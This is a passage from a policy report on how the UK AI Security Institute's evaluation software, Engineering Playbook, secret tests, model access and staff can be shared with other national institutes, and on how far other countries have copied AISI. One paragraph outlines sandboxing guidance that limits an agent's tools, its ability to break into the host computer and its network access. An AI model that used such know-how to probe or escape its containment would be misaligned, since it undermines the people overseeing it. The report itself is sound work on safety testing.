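Software is the easiest thing to share. Any institute can download Inspect and a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests. In June 2026 AISI also published its Engineering Playbook, which UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes as a guide to the systems around those tests. It has five parts:

- writing and scoring tests
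- isolating agents according to the risk
- connecting to developers' models while tracking use and cost
- giving researchers the computers and data they need
- running very large open models

These tools can save a new team a lot of time. Apollo Research dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect. It said some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. If the tools saved a new institute six months' work by three engineers, that would be worth about £216,000 at AISI's level 5 cost, roughly a quarter of the annual cost of the five-person team described earlier.

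The institute would still need people who can use the tools safely. When AISI released the software, it explained that its sandboxing guidance separates limits on a model's tools, on its ability to break into the host computer, and on its network connections. AISI had both the software and the guidance in July 2026 and still gave agents an open internet connection.

Secret test questions are harder to share than software, because each new user increases the risk that a developer will see them. One institute can run its secret test for another and share only the score, but the second institute then has to trust work it can't inspect.

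Model access is even harder to share, because the developer decides who gets it. A country without access may receive a partner's conclusions, but the developer's terms may limit how much detail the partner can pass on. Before relying on a partner, a government should ask whether it will learn about a dangerous result before the model's release, since a warning a month after release would be much less useful.

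Governments share classified knowledge about attackers under intelligence agreements, which are usually older than the institutes and cover fewer countries. An institute can tell a partner which tests it ran without revealing the intelligence it used to choose them. The partner can then copy the tests, but it can't judge whether they suit the threats it faces.

Experienced staff are the hardest to share in large numbers. AISI could lend two of its more than 100 technical staff and lose less than 2% of the team. A five-person institute that sent one person to London for six months would lose a fifth of its capacity during that time. That person might learn to spot a badly designed test, though, which is hard to teach in a manual.

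### How far other countries have copied AISI

The OECD describes AISI as having "served as the model" for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. This is doubtful for the United States, because the UK and US announced their institutes in the same month, November 2023. The British taskforce that became AISI had started earlier that year, though, so it may still have influenced the Americans.

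There is better evidence that other institutes have adopted AISI's tools. AISI helped CAISI adopt its software for isolating agents, and reports that "other government institutions" have adopted both that software and Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri likewise write that several national institutes use Inspect. Neither account names those institutes, so confirming that Inspect is an international standard would require asking each institute what it uses. Singapore ran its parts of the 2025 exercises on Moonshot, although it may use Inspect for other work.

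Several countries influence testing methods. The UK coordinates the network, but the network's first guidance builds on earlier work, including guidance from NIST in the United States. NIST claims that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Singapore and the UK each led part of every joint exercise.

Fewer governments have copied how AISI is organised. Most put their institutes somewhere other than a ministry, and none of these accounts describes another country adopting AISI's pay scales, hiring exemption or methods of contracting. UK AISI invites organisations to use the Playbook as a reference for "building their own AISI", but it covers the technical systems, so a government that follows it will still have to recruit staff and persuade developers to hand over their models.
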